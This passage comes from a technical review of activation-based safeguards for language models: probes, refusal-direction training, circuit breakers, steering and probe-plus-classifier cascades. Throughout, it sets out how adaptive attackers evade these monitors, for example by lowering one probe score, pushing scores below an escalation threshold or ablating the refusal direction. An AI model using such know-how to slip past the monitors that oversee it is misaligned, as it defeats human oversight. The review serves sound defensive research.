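Combining several tokens almost removed the effect of a few local mistakes. But the mean over all tokens did worst when mistakes were everywhere, because it weights damaged tokens the same as the rest, while attention and the maximum can favour tokens that still carry a clear signal. A rule chosen for one kind of disturbance can therefore make a monitor weaker against another. Similarly, the maximum solved the problem of long attacks in Gemini but caused more false alarms.

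David and colleagues also retrained the last-token probe on prompts with random combinations of similar mistakes. Recall on the prompts with mistakes near the end rose from 85.4% to 93.8%, which recovered about 70% of the loss and left a gap of 3.7 points. Recall on clean prompts did not fall. The test was favourable to the probe because the mistakes came from the same families as those in training, and an attacker could choose others.

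A better remedy was to add a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, read the activation at the end of that text, and discard the text before the model replied. The effect of the typos had largely faded by the end of the added text. A probe retrained at that position had a recall of 99.3% on clean prompts and 98.7% on prompts with typos.

Typos hurt the probes less than unfamiliar data did. When David and colleagues tested the probes on a dataset left out of training, the AUC of the five kinds of probe fell from about 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, even without typos. On the seven left-out datasets that contained both harmless and malicious prompts, the last-token probe's recall at a 1% false positive rate was 38.9%, and the added text raised it only to 47.2%. The figures above 97% therefore apply to requests that resemble the training data.

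None of these tests involved an adaptive attacker, because the researchers did not choose the mistakes to target a particular probe's score. They tested the probes only on Llama and did not measure how often a prompt both avoided detection and produced compliance. Some evidence suggests that typos can also affect the model's own safeguards. A language model judged 294 pairs of replies to malicious prompts with and without mistakes, and found that 15 changed from refusal to compliance when mistakes were added and 12 changed from compliance to refusal. An adaptive attacker would look for mistakes that both avoid detection and produce compliance, and could keep those that worked.

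### Developers who attacked their own monitors

Some developers have tried to measure joint success under an adaptive attack. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, built a monitor for prompt injection that reads how the model divides its attention. For each attention head, they take the attention that the last input token pays to the developer's instructions and to the untrusted data, and calculate

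ρ = attention to instructions / (attention to instructions + attention to data)

A value near 1 means that the head mostly attends to the instructions. Two linear probes take these values from all the heads as input. One estimates whether the data contain an injected instruction, and the other whether the model will follow it. BASIS blocks the input only if both scores exceed their thresholds. The probes use attention shares rather than activations, so the results are indirect evidence about defences that use a direction in activation space.

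The second probe is meant to avoid unnecessary blocking. When Qwen3 8B classified the sentiment of texts under a basic set of instructions, it ignored 322 of 500 injected instructions. A detector that responded to every injection would have blocked all 322 inputs, even though the model handled them correctly. BASIS blocked 12.4% of them.

In the adaptive test, Qin and colleagues let attackers see the probes' scores. They ran two attack methods against each probe, with 50 attempts per pairing, using one model, one task and one set of instructions. Ordinary injections controlled the model 10% of the time, and BASIS caught 94.0% of those, so 0.6% of all ordinary injections both controlled the model and evaded BASIS. In the worst adaptive case, which targeted the probe that predicts obedience, 45 of the 50 attempts controlled the model and BASIS caught 33 of them. The other 12 evaded it, which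 is 24.0% of all attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 14% and 37%.

In the other three combinations, the model obeyed nearly every injection, but BASIS blocked all the successful ones. This is encouraging, but it may reflect weak attacks more than a strong defence. BASIS blocks an input only if it exceeds both thresholds, so an attacker needs to lower only one of the two scores. Unlike in the earlier calculation for several probes, the attacker can choose whichever score requires the smaller change. An attacker would also choose the method that worked, so the 24.0% matters more than an average over the four combinations.

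A monitor could also run after the model has begun to reply. This might help when a service lets users write the opening words of the reply, because those words can lead the model to comply before it has a chance to refuse. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, proposed a probe that reads the first few tokens the model generates. The paper originally reported that the probe caught 65% of attacks designed with knowledge of it on Llama and none on Mistral. Mitra later added a note that errors in the evaluation code leave the empirical results unsupported, so neither figure is evidence for or against reading the reply.

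Mitra maintains, on theoretical grounds that do not depend on those experiments, that a defence that acts based on how closely an activation at one layer resembles benign ones cannot stop an attack whose activations pass that check. This is true almost by definition, and it does not show whether an attacker can produce such activations and still get a harmful answer. Bailey and colleagues reported at ICLR 2026 that attacks could cut the recall of harmfulness probes from 100% to 0% while jailbreaks still succeeded 90% of the time, although some probe architectures were more robust.

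## Defences that train or steer the model along a direction

Monitoring a model does not make it safer against requests that get past the monitor. Many jailbreaks weaken the model's refusal signal, so several research groups have trained the model itself to refuse even when that signal is missing.

The earlier example of a model that adds up several signals shows how such training could work. Suppose the signals on a harmful request are 2, 2 and 1, and the model refuses if the total exceeds 4. During training, the developer removes the first signal and penalises the model for complying. This strengthens the other two signals, perhaps to 3 and 2, so that they add up to 5 and the model refuses without the first. But if an attacker instead removes the signal that has grown to 3, the remaining total is 2 + 2 = 4, and the model complies. A test that removes only the first signal would miss this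 weakness.

### Refusing without the refusal signal

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, proposed a method of this kind, called ReFAT. They first checked whether removing the refusal direction closely imitates a real jailbreak. In three chat models, they measured how successful jailbreaks from four existing attack methods changed the activation at the end of a harmful request. In all but the earliest layers, the activations moved against the refusal direction far more than chance would explain. Restoring the component along that direction to its usual level for harmful requests sharply reduced the success of all four methods.

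Yu and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks in general work by ablating the refusal direction. That may be too broad, because Chua and colleagues later found that automatically reworded requests could jailbreak Llama 3.1 while the refusal signal was still present. Training a model to refuse without the signal may not help much against such requests.

ReFAT recomputes the refusal direction for every training batch from random samples of harmful and harmless instructions. It then ablates the direction from the model's activations on the harmful instructions and trains the model to refuse them anyway. Its version of ablation replaces the removed component with the average for harmless requests:

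x' = x − (x·r)r + c·r

where c is the average of x·r over harmless requests. In the first worked example, harmless requests averaged (2, 1) and r was (0.6, 0.8), so c is 2. The activation (4, 3) becomes (2.32, 0.76), whereas plain ablation gave (1.12, −0.84). Yu and colleagues added this term because setting the component to zero had noticeably damaged the model's performance in early trials.

The method is a shortcut for a much more expensive kind of adversarial training, which has this aim:

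choose weights to maximise: mean over harmful requests of [ min over δ of safety(x + δ) ]

Here δ is any permitted shift of the activations, and the safety score rises as refusal becomes more likely relative to compliance. Finding the worst δ for each request takes many steps of computation, so ReFAT uses ablation instead, based on evidence that ablation comes close to the worst shift. Yu and colleagues report that ReFAT consistently lowered the success rates of a range of attacks on three models and preserved general abilities such as question answering.

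In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed DeepRefusal, a related method that fixes the direction before training begins. They compute one direction the same way as Arditi and colleagues and use it at every layer. During training, they randomly select each layer with a 50% chance, then remove the component along the direction from each token's activation in that layer with a 50% chance, so any one activation loses it about a quarter of the time. They do this to tokens in the reply as well as the request, so the model has to be able to start refusing partway through an answer.

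The training data also include harmful requests followed by the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful reply, which the model must learn to abandon. The loss is

0.2 × [−log p(refusal, given a harmful request and the start of a harmful reply)] + 0.8 × [−log p(correct reply, given a request)]

where p is the probability that the model gives the reply while the random ablation is running. The correct reply is a refusal for harmful requests and a normal answer for harmless ones. Each term is zero when the model is certain to give the right reply and grows as that reply becomes less likely.

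Xie and colleagues compared DeepRefusal with other defences on Llama 3 8B. The table gives attack success rates in percent. In the last two columns, a white-box attacker ablates a refusal direction while the model runs. The attacker takes the direction from either the original model or the defended model.

| Training | Disguise as code | Optimised suffix | Harmful opening to the reply | Original direction removed | Recomputed direction removed |
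|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the developer's | 87.1 | 24.0 | 86.8 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 58.8 | 62.0 | 82.7 | 70.8 | 83.5 |
| Circuit breakers | 45.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 48.0 | 1.2 |
| Latent adversarial training | 49.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 87.5 | 91.0 |
| DeepRefusal | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

DeepRefusal did nearly as well on Gemma 7B, but two results on other models were much worse. In Mistral 7B, disguising requests as code still succeeded 73.5% of the time, down from 86.5%. In Llama 2 7B, removing the original direction never succeeded after training, but removing a recomputed direction succeeded 36.9% of the time, so a developer who tested only the original direction would have missed the weakness. This fits the example above, in which training moved the weak point.

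Fixing the direction in advance reduced this problem on Llama 3. When Xie and colleagues instead recomputed the direction during training, as ReFAT does, attacks that removed a direction from the trained model succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the fixed version. They found that the recomputed directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal, so training often ablated the wrong direction. This comparison tested a variant of DeepRefusal, not ReFAT itself, so it does not refute the results of Yu and colleagues.

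Xie and colleagues also tried three other ways of finding a direction to remove from Llama 3, including two based on the concept cones described earlier. Attacks using these directions succeeded between 47% and 91% of the time on the original model and at most 1.3% of the time on the trained one. This is good evidence that the defence works against attackers who edit activations along a single direction. The tests did not remove several directions together, which was necessary to defeat refusal in Qwen3 8B.

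The training made the model more cautious. DeepRefusal refused 29% of 200 harmless prompts that sounded harmful, compared with 39.5% for ordinary refusal training and 16.5% for circuit breakers. With the same training data, DeepRefusal's rate rose from 20% with no ablation to 49.5% with ablation at every layer and token. Llama 3 kept its general knowledge and lost about three percentage points on a mathematics test, but its score for conversation quality fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10.

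### Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training

Two of the defences in the table date from 2024 and do not use a chosen refusal direction. Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers, whose training loss has two parts:

loss = similarity to the original activations on harmful text + change from the original activations on harmless text

The first part of the training loss falls as the model's activations on harmful text become closer to perpendicular to their original directions. The second part keeps the model's behaviour on harmless text the same. A model trained this way often produces nonsense when it would otherwise have given a harmful answer.

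*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes latent adversarial training, which ReFAT approximates with less compute. At each step, a program searches for a small shift in the hidden activations that makes the model behave harmfully, and the developer then trains the model to behave well despite the shift. The shift, δ in the notation above, can point in any direction up to a maximum length.

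Optimised suffixes and harmful openings succeeded at most 2% of the time against both defences on Llama 3, but other attacks succeeded far more often. Disguising a request as code defeated each defence almost half the time, and removing the refusal direction defeated latent adversarial training about nine times in ten. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues, described earlier, defeated circuit breakers completely.

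The circuit breaker results also show that a white-box test can overstate a defence's strength if it uses only a direction recomputed from the defended model. On the defended Llama 3, removing the recomputed direction succeeded only 1.2% of the time, while removing the undefended model's direction succeeded 48% of the time. The training had apparently made the useful direction harder to find with the usual method, but the model still depended on it. Gradient masking can similarly mislead tests that follow gradients. A tester with white-box access should therefore try directions from earlier versions of the model as well as recomputed ones.

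Circuit breakers may greatly reduce a model's abilities, but the evidence is unclear. Xie and colleagues report that circuit breakers cut Llama 3's score on the mathematics test from 75.4% to 42.8%. However, the scores they give for Llama 3 and Mistral with circuit breakers are identical to two decimal places on both mathematics and general knowledge, so one model's scores were probably copied from the other's by mistake.

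### Making disguised requests look like plain ones

A model often refuses a plainly worded harmful request but answers a disguised version of it. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) tries to remove this difference by making the model's activations on the two versions match. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, applied it to five models that reason at length before they answer. The loss is

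sum over layers and shared tokens of | activation on the disguised request − original model's activation on the plain request |²

The plain and disguised versions of a request are worded differently, so they share only about six formatting tokens, which mark the end of the request and the start of the reply. These are among the positions from which researchers usually extract the refusal direction. For each model, Shah and colleagues used about 100 pairs of requests and, to limit side effects, 100 harmless instructions.

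They also trained ACT against prompt injection, using pairs of documents with and without an injected instruction. For both uses, they tested the defence by training a separate language model from scratch to attack each combination of model and defence, rewarding it for attempts that worked. The attackers learned from the defended model's replies and had no access to its activations.

The table gives success rates in percent. A jailbreak counted as successful if any of 40 attempts at a harmful request got a harmful answer, and an injection counted as successful if any of eight attempts controlled the start of the reply. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, before and after ACT training against jailbreaks.

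| Model | Jailbreaks, undefended | Jailbreaks, ACT | Injections, undefended | Injections, ACT | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94 | 1 | 100 | 37.0 | 83.1, 75.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 100 | 0 | 96.3 | 59.3 | 80.3, 75.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 100 | 14 | 100 | 63.0 | 60.9, 57.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 88 | 33 | 100 | 96.3 | 69.6, 66.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97 | 0 | 90.9 | 49.5 | 75.9, 70.1 |

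ACT nearly eliminated jailbreaks in three of the five models. Training the models to give the same written output on both versions worked less well. Adaptive jailbreaks succeeded between 1% and 57% of the time after this training, always at least as often as with ACT. However, it lowered MMLU scores by at most 2.4 points, compared with up to 7.9 for ACT.

ACT's results against injections show how much a fixed test can overstate a defence's robustness. On Gemma, a standard set of injections succeeded 2.0% of the time, but the trained attacker succeeded on 96.3% of examples. Some of that difference comes from counting the best of eight attempts, but eight independent attempts with a 2.0% chance each would succeed on only about 15% of examples, so the rest must come from the attacker's ability to adapt.

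The low jailbreak rates are harder to interpret. This kind of attacker improves by comparing its better attempts with its worse ones, so it learns little if a model refuses almost everything and all the attempts score about the same. The same training produced attackers that succeeded at least 88% of the time on undefended models, so the method works in general, but a rate near zero might still be partly due to a poorly trained attacker. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that attacks they did not test, such as white-box attacks that use gradients, could evade the defence.

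ACT training produced a direction in each layer, although Shah and colleagues did not choose one for it. They computed these directions by subtracting the original model's activations from the trained model's and averaging the differences. In Qwen3 8B, adding the directions strongly enough to the undefended model made it refuse almost all jailbreaks, and subtracting them from the trained model made it comply with most. The effect was clear in both Qwen models and partial in the other three. An attacker who can edit activations could therefore undo much of the defence in Qwen, but would need both the original and trained models to compute the directions this way.

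### Training a model against a probe

The defences so far train the model on its replies or on matching pairs of activations. A developer could also penalise the model directly whenever a probe scores its activations as harmful, but the model might learn to avoid detection by the probe without changing its behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on two models that readily answer harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusal direction removed.

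At each step, the model writes replies, and the probe gives every token a score z. The loss for a single probe is

mean over tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β × (change in the model's answers to harmless requests)

The first term falls to zero once every token scores −1 or lower, and β sets how strongly the second term preserves ordinary behaviour. The researchers either froze the probe at the start or kept updating it on labelled examples as the model changed.

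Suppose that harmful text scores 2 and harmless text scores −2. If training shifts every activation so that all scores fall by 3, the scores become −1 and −5. The frozen probe no longer flags the harmful text and its loss is zero, but the two kinds of text are as far apart as before and the model can behave exactly as it did. The researchers observed this kind of shift in their models. An updated probe would move its boundary back between the two groups, so the penalty would continue. In the experiments, the updated probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees as the model changed.

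The next table gives StrongREJECT scores, which measure how fully an answer complies with a harmful request on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers tested 40 requests that they had not used in training and applied two standard attacks: an optimised suffix and a harmful opening to the reply.

| Model and training | No attack | Optimised suffix | Harmful opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
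| Mistral, frozen probe | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Mistral, updated probe | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Mistral, 16 updated non-linear probes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Altered Llama 3, before training | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Altered Llama 3, frozen probe | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Altered Llama 3, updated probe | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Altered Llama 3, 16 updated non-linear probes | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Updating the probe made a large difference in both models. For comparison, the ordinary Llama 3 8B, with its refusal training intact, scored 0.10 against the suffix and 0.59 against the harmful opening. The researchers call their results a promising proof of concept but say they cannot establish security, because the two attacks are "not adaptive to the probe intervention". They cite Bailey and colleagues, who found that attacks designed against such defences can get around them.

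A low score also doesn't mean that the model refused, since explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the replies from the models trained with updated probes. Some replies reinterpreted the request, for example by treating a question about a bomb as one about cooking. Many, particularly from Mistral, were broken or repetitive text. The loss rewards activations that look harmless but does not specify what a good answer is. The models kept at least 95% of their original performance on standard tests, but only because the researchers selected versions that met this condition.

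Removing refusal directions has little effect on these models because they hardly use refusal. A standard tool that finds and removes directions controlling refusals raised the ordinary Llama 3's score from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of the models trained with updated probes by between −0.03 and +0.07. An attacker who instead targeted the harmfulness signal used in training might do better, but the researchers did not test this.

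A new linear probe could still detect harmful text in the trained models. Its AUC was 0.85 to 0.90, close to the 0.88 and 0.89 measured before training. A developer could therefore train a model against one probe and monitor it with another, at least when users do not try to evade the monitor.

### Steering towards refusal at run time

Steering can strengthen refusal without any training, but a constant push along the refusal direction affects harmless requests too. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, examined a version that adjusts to the request:

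x' = x + α(x·r)r

The direction r has length 1, and α sets the strength. At α = 1, the formula doubles any refusal signal, so (4, 3) becomes (6.88, 6.84) and its component along r rises from 4.8 to 9.6. At α = −1, the formula removes that component, which is directional ablation.

D'Incà and colleagues extracted refusal directions from text and applied them to three models that also accept images. Steering at most layers made the models refuse harmful images more often than harmless ones, but the side effects depended heavily on the layer and the steering strength. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, steering made the model refuse 96.4% of harmless requests. In Qwen3-VL and InternVL, stronger steering increased refusals of harmful images but also increased needless refusals and lowered scores on ordinary tasks.

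Most of the needless refusals occurred because image activations had a positive component along the refusal direction whatever the image showed, so the formula amplified a signal unrelated to harm. D'Incà and colleagues estimated this component from randomly coloured images and subtracted it before measuring the refusal signal. Their final method also leaves the activation unchanged if the remaining signal is negative, and limits the size of each step.

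This kind of steering has the same weakness as a monitor that reads the refusal direction. If a jailbreak lowers the refusal signal to −1, the basic formula at α = 1 changes it to −2 and makes the model more likely to comply. The final method avoids this harm but gives no protection, because it does nothing when the signal is negative. D'Incà and colleagues report a 59.4% gain in refusals by Qwen3-VL on a video jailbreak benchmark, but that test did not include attackers who tried to suppress the signal that controls the steering.

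Adding a constant amount avoids this problem, because the size of the push does not depend on the request. For example, adding the ACT directions at moderate strength caused almost no refusals of harmless requests in Qwen3 8B. At the highest strength, the undefended model refused nearly all jailbreaks, but also about 21% of harmless requests. For Mistral, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that training with updated probes consistently gave a better balance of safety and usefulness than two run-time steering methods.

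Steering a model for another purpose can also weaken refusal. In one example from Li and colleagues, steering a model towards "self-awareness" let 42% of harmful requests succeed, and adding simple attacks raised this to 80%.

### Was the attacker aimed at the mechanism?

Success rates from these studies are not directly comparable because the models, requests and judges differ. It is more useful to compare whether the attacker in each test targeted the mechanism that the defence relies on. The table gives the test that came closest to targeting that mechanism.

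| Defence | Closest test | Aimed at the mechanism? | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFAT, as a variant of DeepRefusal | Removing a recomputed refusal direction | Yes, by editing activations | 75.8% |
| DeepRefusal | Removing a recomputed refusal direction | Yes, by editing activations | 0.2% on Llama 3, 36.9% on Llama 2 |
| Circuit breakers | Text attacks by Nasr and colleagues | At the defended model as a whole | 100% |
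| Latent adversarial training | Removing a recomputed refusal direction | Partly, since it trains against shifts in general | 91.0% |
| ACT | Attackers trained on the defended model's replies | At the defended model as a whole | 0% to 33% for jailbreaks, 37% to 96% for injections |
| Training against updated probes | Two standard attacks and removal of refusal directions | No | Low harmfulness scores |
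| Run-time steering | Existing video jailbreaks | No | More refusals than without steering |

*Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how small changes to a model's activations affect its safety. The most vulnerable layer moved after training for robustness, so an attacker has to look for it again in the trained model. A developer who retests only the layer that was weakest before training could wrongly conclude that the training worked. Some requests were vulnerable at every layer, and the effects of small changes accumulated as the model wrote its reply.

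*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025), an earlier paper on the same test, includes a measure that allows for this by counting a request as vulnerable if the attack succeeds at any layer. The measure uses the worst layer for each request, just as the worst-case rule uses the worst attack for each input.

Xie and colleagues call editing activations an unrealistically strong setting, although it is realistic for open-weight models. The ACT and circuit breaker tests are the most relevant to hosted services, because those attackers changed only the text and adapted it to the defended model. However, neither group worked from a known direction. No attacker in the table's tests both knew the direction and tried to move the activations along it through wording alone, so the tests do not show how much that knowledge would help.

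## Combining an internal signal with other safeguards

A company that monitors activations can also use other safeguards, such as refusal training and a separate text classifier. An attacker then has to get past all of them with the same request. This adds less difficulty if the safeguards tend to miss the same requests.

### Shared misses

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, and the service blocks a request if either one flags it. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks. If both always miss the same attacks, the joint figure is 10% and the second detector adds nothing. For two detectors with the same miss rate m, and a correlation ρ between their misses,

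joint miss rate = m² + ρ·m(1 − m)

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the misses have correlation ρ, the rate is 1% plus 9% times ρ. A correlation of 0.2 gives 2.8%, almost three times the rate for independent misses, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%. Detectors trained on the same examples will probably share many of their misses.

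These rates describe a fixed collection of attacks. An adaptive attacker looks for phrasings that both detectors miss and reuses them, so the joint miss rate on that attacker's attempts can approach 100%. Even if each attempt has an independent 1% chance of evading both detectors, someone who tries 100 unrelated phrasings has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. The second detector still lengthens the search, which gives the company more time to notice it.

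In a cascade, the second detector checks only what the first has flagged, so an attack gets through if either detector misses it. If each independently misses 10% of attacks, the cascade misses 10% + 0.9 × 10% = 19%, more than either detector alone. Cascades save money and reduce false alarms, but they catch about as many attacks as the more expensive second detector would alone only if the first flags nearly every attack.

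*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) measures how much each layer of one such system contributed. Anthropic guarded one of its Claude models with two classifiers, themselves language models, one reading the request and the other reading the reply. It then replayed a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break the system. A model with no refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and refusal training lowered this only to about 14%. Adding the request classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding the reply classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%. Refusal training probably did so little because the participants had written their prompts to get past it. The reply classifier stopped three quarters of the harmful answers that the earlier layers missed, so its misses clearly differed from theirs.

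### A probe in front of a text classifier

That system judged requests and replies separately. In later tests, attackers found ways to make each look harmless on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). It used about 50% more compute, so they added a smaller classifier as a first stage. In the final version, they replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

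The probe scores every exchange as the model writes its reply. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a final score above zero. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 0.2 and the system blocks the exchange, although the attacker has fooled the classifier. If the attacker can also lower the probe's score to 1, the final score falls to −0.35 and the system allows the exchange. If the attacker can push the probe's score below the first threshold, the classifier never runs, so the probe matters more than its weight of 0.55 suggests.

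Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of real traffic without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%, which would have been refused if blocking had been on. Because escalation does not interrupt the user, the probe's threshold can be much lower than if the probe blocked exchanges by itself. Using a probe as the first stage also saves money, because the small classifier it replaced had accounted for about 77% of the earlier cascade's cost.

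The team compared the scores of a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with those of text classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, to see whether their errors differed. The probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two text classifiers, even though the probe had learned from another text classifier's labels.

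The comparison slightly overstates how well the averages perform, because the team chose the weights for each average on the same exchanges that it used for testing. A low correlation over all exchanges also doesn't rule out shared misses on the few attacks that matter most. The exchanges were a fixed set, so the comparison does not show how far the errors would still differ if an attacker tried to make them coincide.

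### What the red-teaming counts support

The team paid outside participants to attack four versions of the system. The participants had to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would draw detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. The team called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The table adds 95% intervals for the discovery rates, assuming that discoveries are independent and their number follows a Poisson distribution.

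| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval | Cost relative to first system | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade of text classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
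| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system had the lowest rate, and Cunningham and colleagues describe it as the most robust of the four. But its rate is based on a single discovery, which is compatible with an expected number from 0.025 to 5.57. Dividing these bounds by 198 thousand queries gives the interval in the last row. The first system's 13 discoveries are compatible with an expected 6.9 to 22.2, or 0.0100 to 0.0320 per thousand queries. The two rate intervals overlap for most of their length.

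Overlapping intervals don't prove that two rates are equal, so a direct comparison is better. If the first and final systems were equally easy to break, the 14 discoveries would on average be split between them in proportion to the number of queries. The final system would then have about a 15% chance of accounting for at most one of the 14. The same calculation for the final system and the two-stage cascade gives about 51%, so the counts provide no real evidence that adding the probe made the system harder to break.

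The evidence is somewhat better for reading the reply together with the request, which all three newer systems do. The newer systems had 8 discoveries in 993,000 queries between them, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first system. A split at least this favourable to the newer systems would occur by chance between 4% and 5% of the time. Pooling the systems after seeing the results weakens this evidence.

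The true intervals are probably wider, because participants often send many variants of the same idea and so their queries are not independent. Differences between the tests add further uncertainty. The four systems guarded different Claude models, and for the last two systems the team replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards. The choice of questions can matter a great deal. In Sharma and colleagues' programme, only 4 reports succeeded on the hardest of ten questions, while more than 30 succeeded on the easiest.

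The final system uses about an eighth of the computation of the two-stage cascade. Any gain in robustness is much less clear, but the system showed no sign of being easier to break. It refused slightly more traffic than the cascade.

### What the attackers could see

Participants attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours and found no universal jailbreak, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's answer to count as a success. Assuming a constant rate of discovery, this result puts the 95% upper limit at about one universal jailbreak per 580 hours. That is roughly 14 weeks of full-time work for one person, so the result does not rule out success by a patient attacker.

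The participants could query the guarded model and see its replies. For the last two systems, they also received practice questions with the criteria for grading the answers. Cunningham and colleagues largely followed the earlier programme, in which Sharma and colleagues described the system's architecture to participants and told them which of their submitted answers had passed, but not the scores. Neither team mentions sharing a classifier's weights, and Cunningham and colleagues do not mention sharing the probe's direction. In terms of the four levels of knowledge, these attackers knew the type of defence and could query its decisions, which is a realistic threat for a hosted service. The tests do not show what an attacker who knew the direction could do.

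Different testers got different results against the two-stage cascade. An abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* on the ICLR website calls the cascade production-grade and cites more than 560,000 queries in which no attack drew out answers to all eight questions as full as an undefended model's. But a footnote in the fuller paper says that experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that time-limited red-teaming "could severely overestimate system security".

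Accounts of the first generation of constitutional classifiers also differ. Sharma and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, and they attribute one apparent success to a software error that released up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. Anthropic's later summary, *next generation constitutional classifiers*, reports that a bounty programme did find a universal jailbreak. The software error matters because each added safeguard needs code to connect it to the others, and a mistake in that code can make an accurate detector ineffective.

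### The price of evasion

An attack can get past every safeguard and still be of little use if its disguise makes the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect for two attacks that had evaded the first-generation classifiers. They disguised graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond in the same ways and gave them to Claude Opus 4. The model's accuracy was 74.2% on the undisguised questions, 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with the other.

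GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing with the first disguise and about half with the second.

Some disguises probably damage the model's performance more than others because they demand more extra work. The model has to recover the question, solve it and write the answer in an altered form, and some forms are closer than others to text that it handles well. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find new disguises that do less damage. A developer should pay more attention to the working disguise that does the least damage than to the average one, since attackers can choose which to use.

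The losses compound in tasks with several steps. Suppose a task has five steps, each as hard as a GPQA question, and fails if any step is wrong. If errors are independent, the model completes the task 22% of the time without a disguise, 3% with the milder disguise and 0.4% with the more damaging one. Sharma and colleagues make a similar argument with a simplified model of long scientific processes. The protection is weaker against someone who can recognise a wrong answer and ask again, so it mainly hinders people who lack expertise.

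These figures come from attacks on classifiers that read text. Cunningham and colleagues do not report the same measurement for the system with a probe. If an attacker had to disguise a request from both the text classifier and the probe, the answers might get even worse. A count of blocked requests would miss this benefit of combining safeguards. However, one mild disguise might get past both.

### Gemini's cascade

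The cascade that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini relies on the probe more heavily. It has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, and three possible outcomes:

| Probe score | Decision |
|---|---|
| At or below τ₁ | Allow |
| Between τ₁ and τ₂ | Ask a language model to judge the text |
| At or above τ₂ | Flag |

In the Gemini cascade, a high enough probe score determines the result by itself, while in the middle band the language model's judgement replaces the probe's. Anthropic averages the probe and classifier scores, so a low classifier score can outweigh a very high probe score.

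A cascade of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. Sending Flash about 8% of requests gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. The error rose again when Flash received more than the best share of requests, which suggests that the probe was right about some requests that Flash got wrong. The error bars overlap at most settings, and the team chose the best settings using the test results, so the improvement in accuracy is again less certain than the saving in cost.

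The lower threshold, τ₁, matters most for disguised requests. Flash alone missed about half as many attacks rewritten as stories as the probe did, so it must have caught some that the probe missed. In the cascade, Flash can correct the probe only on requests that score above τ₁. An attacker who knows the probe's direction would try to push the score below τ₁ so that only the probe checks the request.

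A developer could limit this weakness by also sending a random sample of low-scoring requests to the language model. With a 1% sample, a single attack would still have a 99% chance of avoiding the sample, but someone who used the same attack 300 times would have a 95% chance of having at least one request read. This would help the developer discover an attack already in use, but it would do little to stop the first success.

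### A label that the text cannot change

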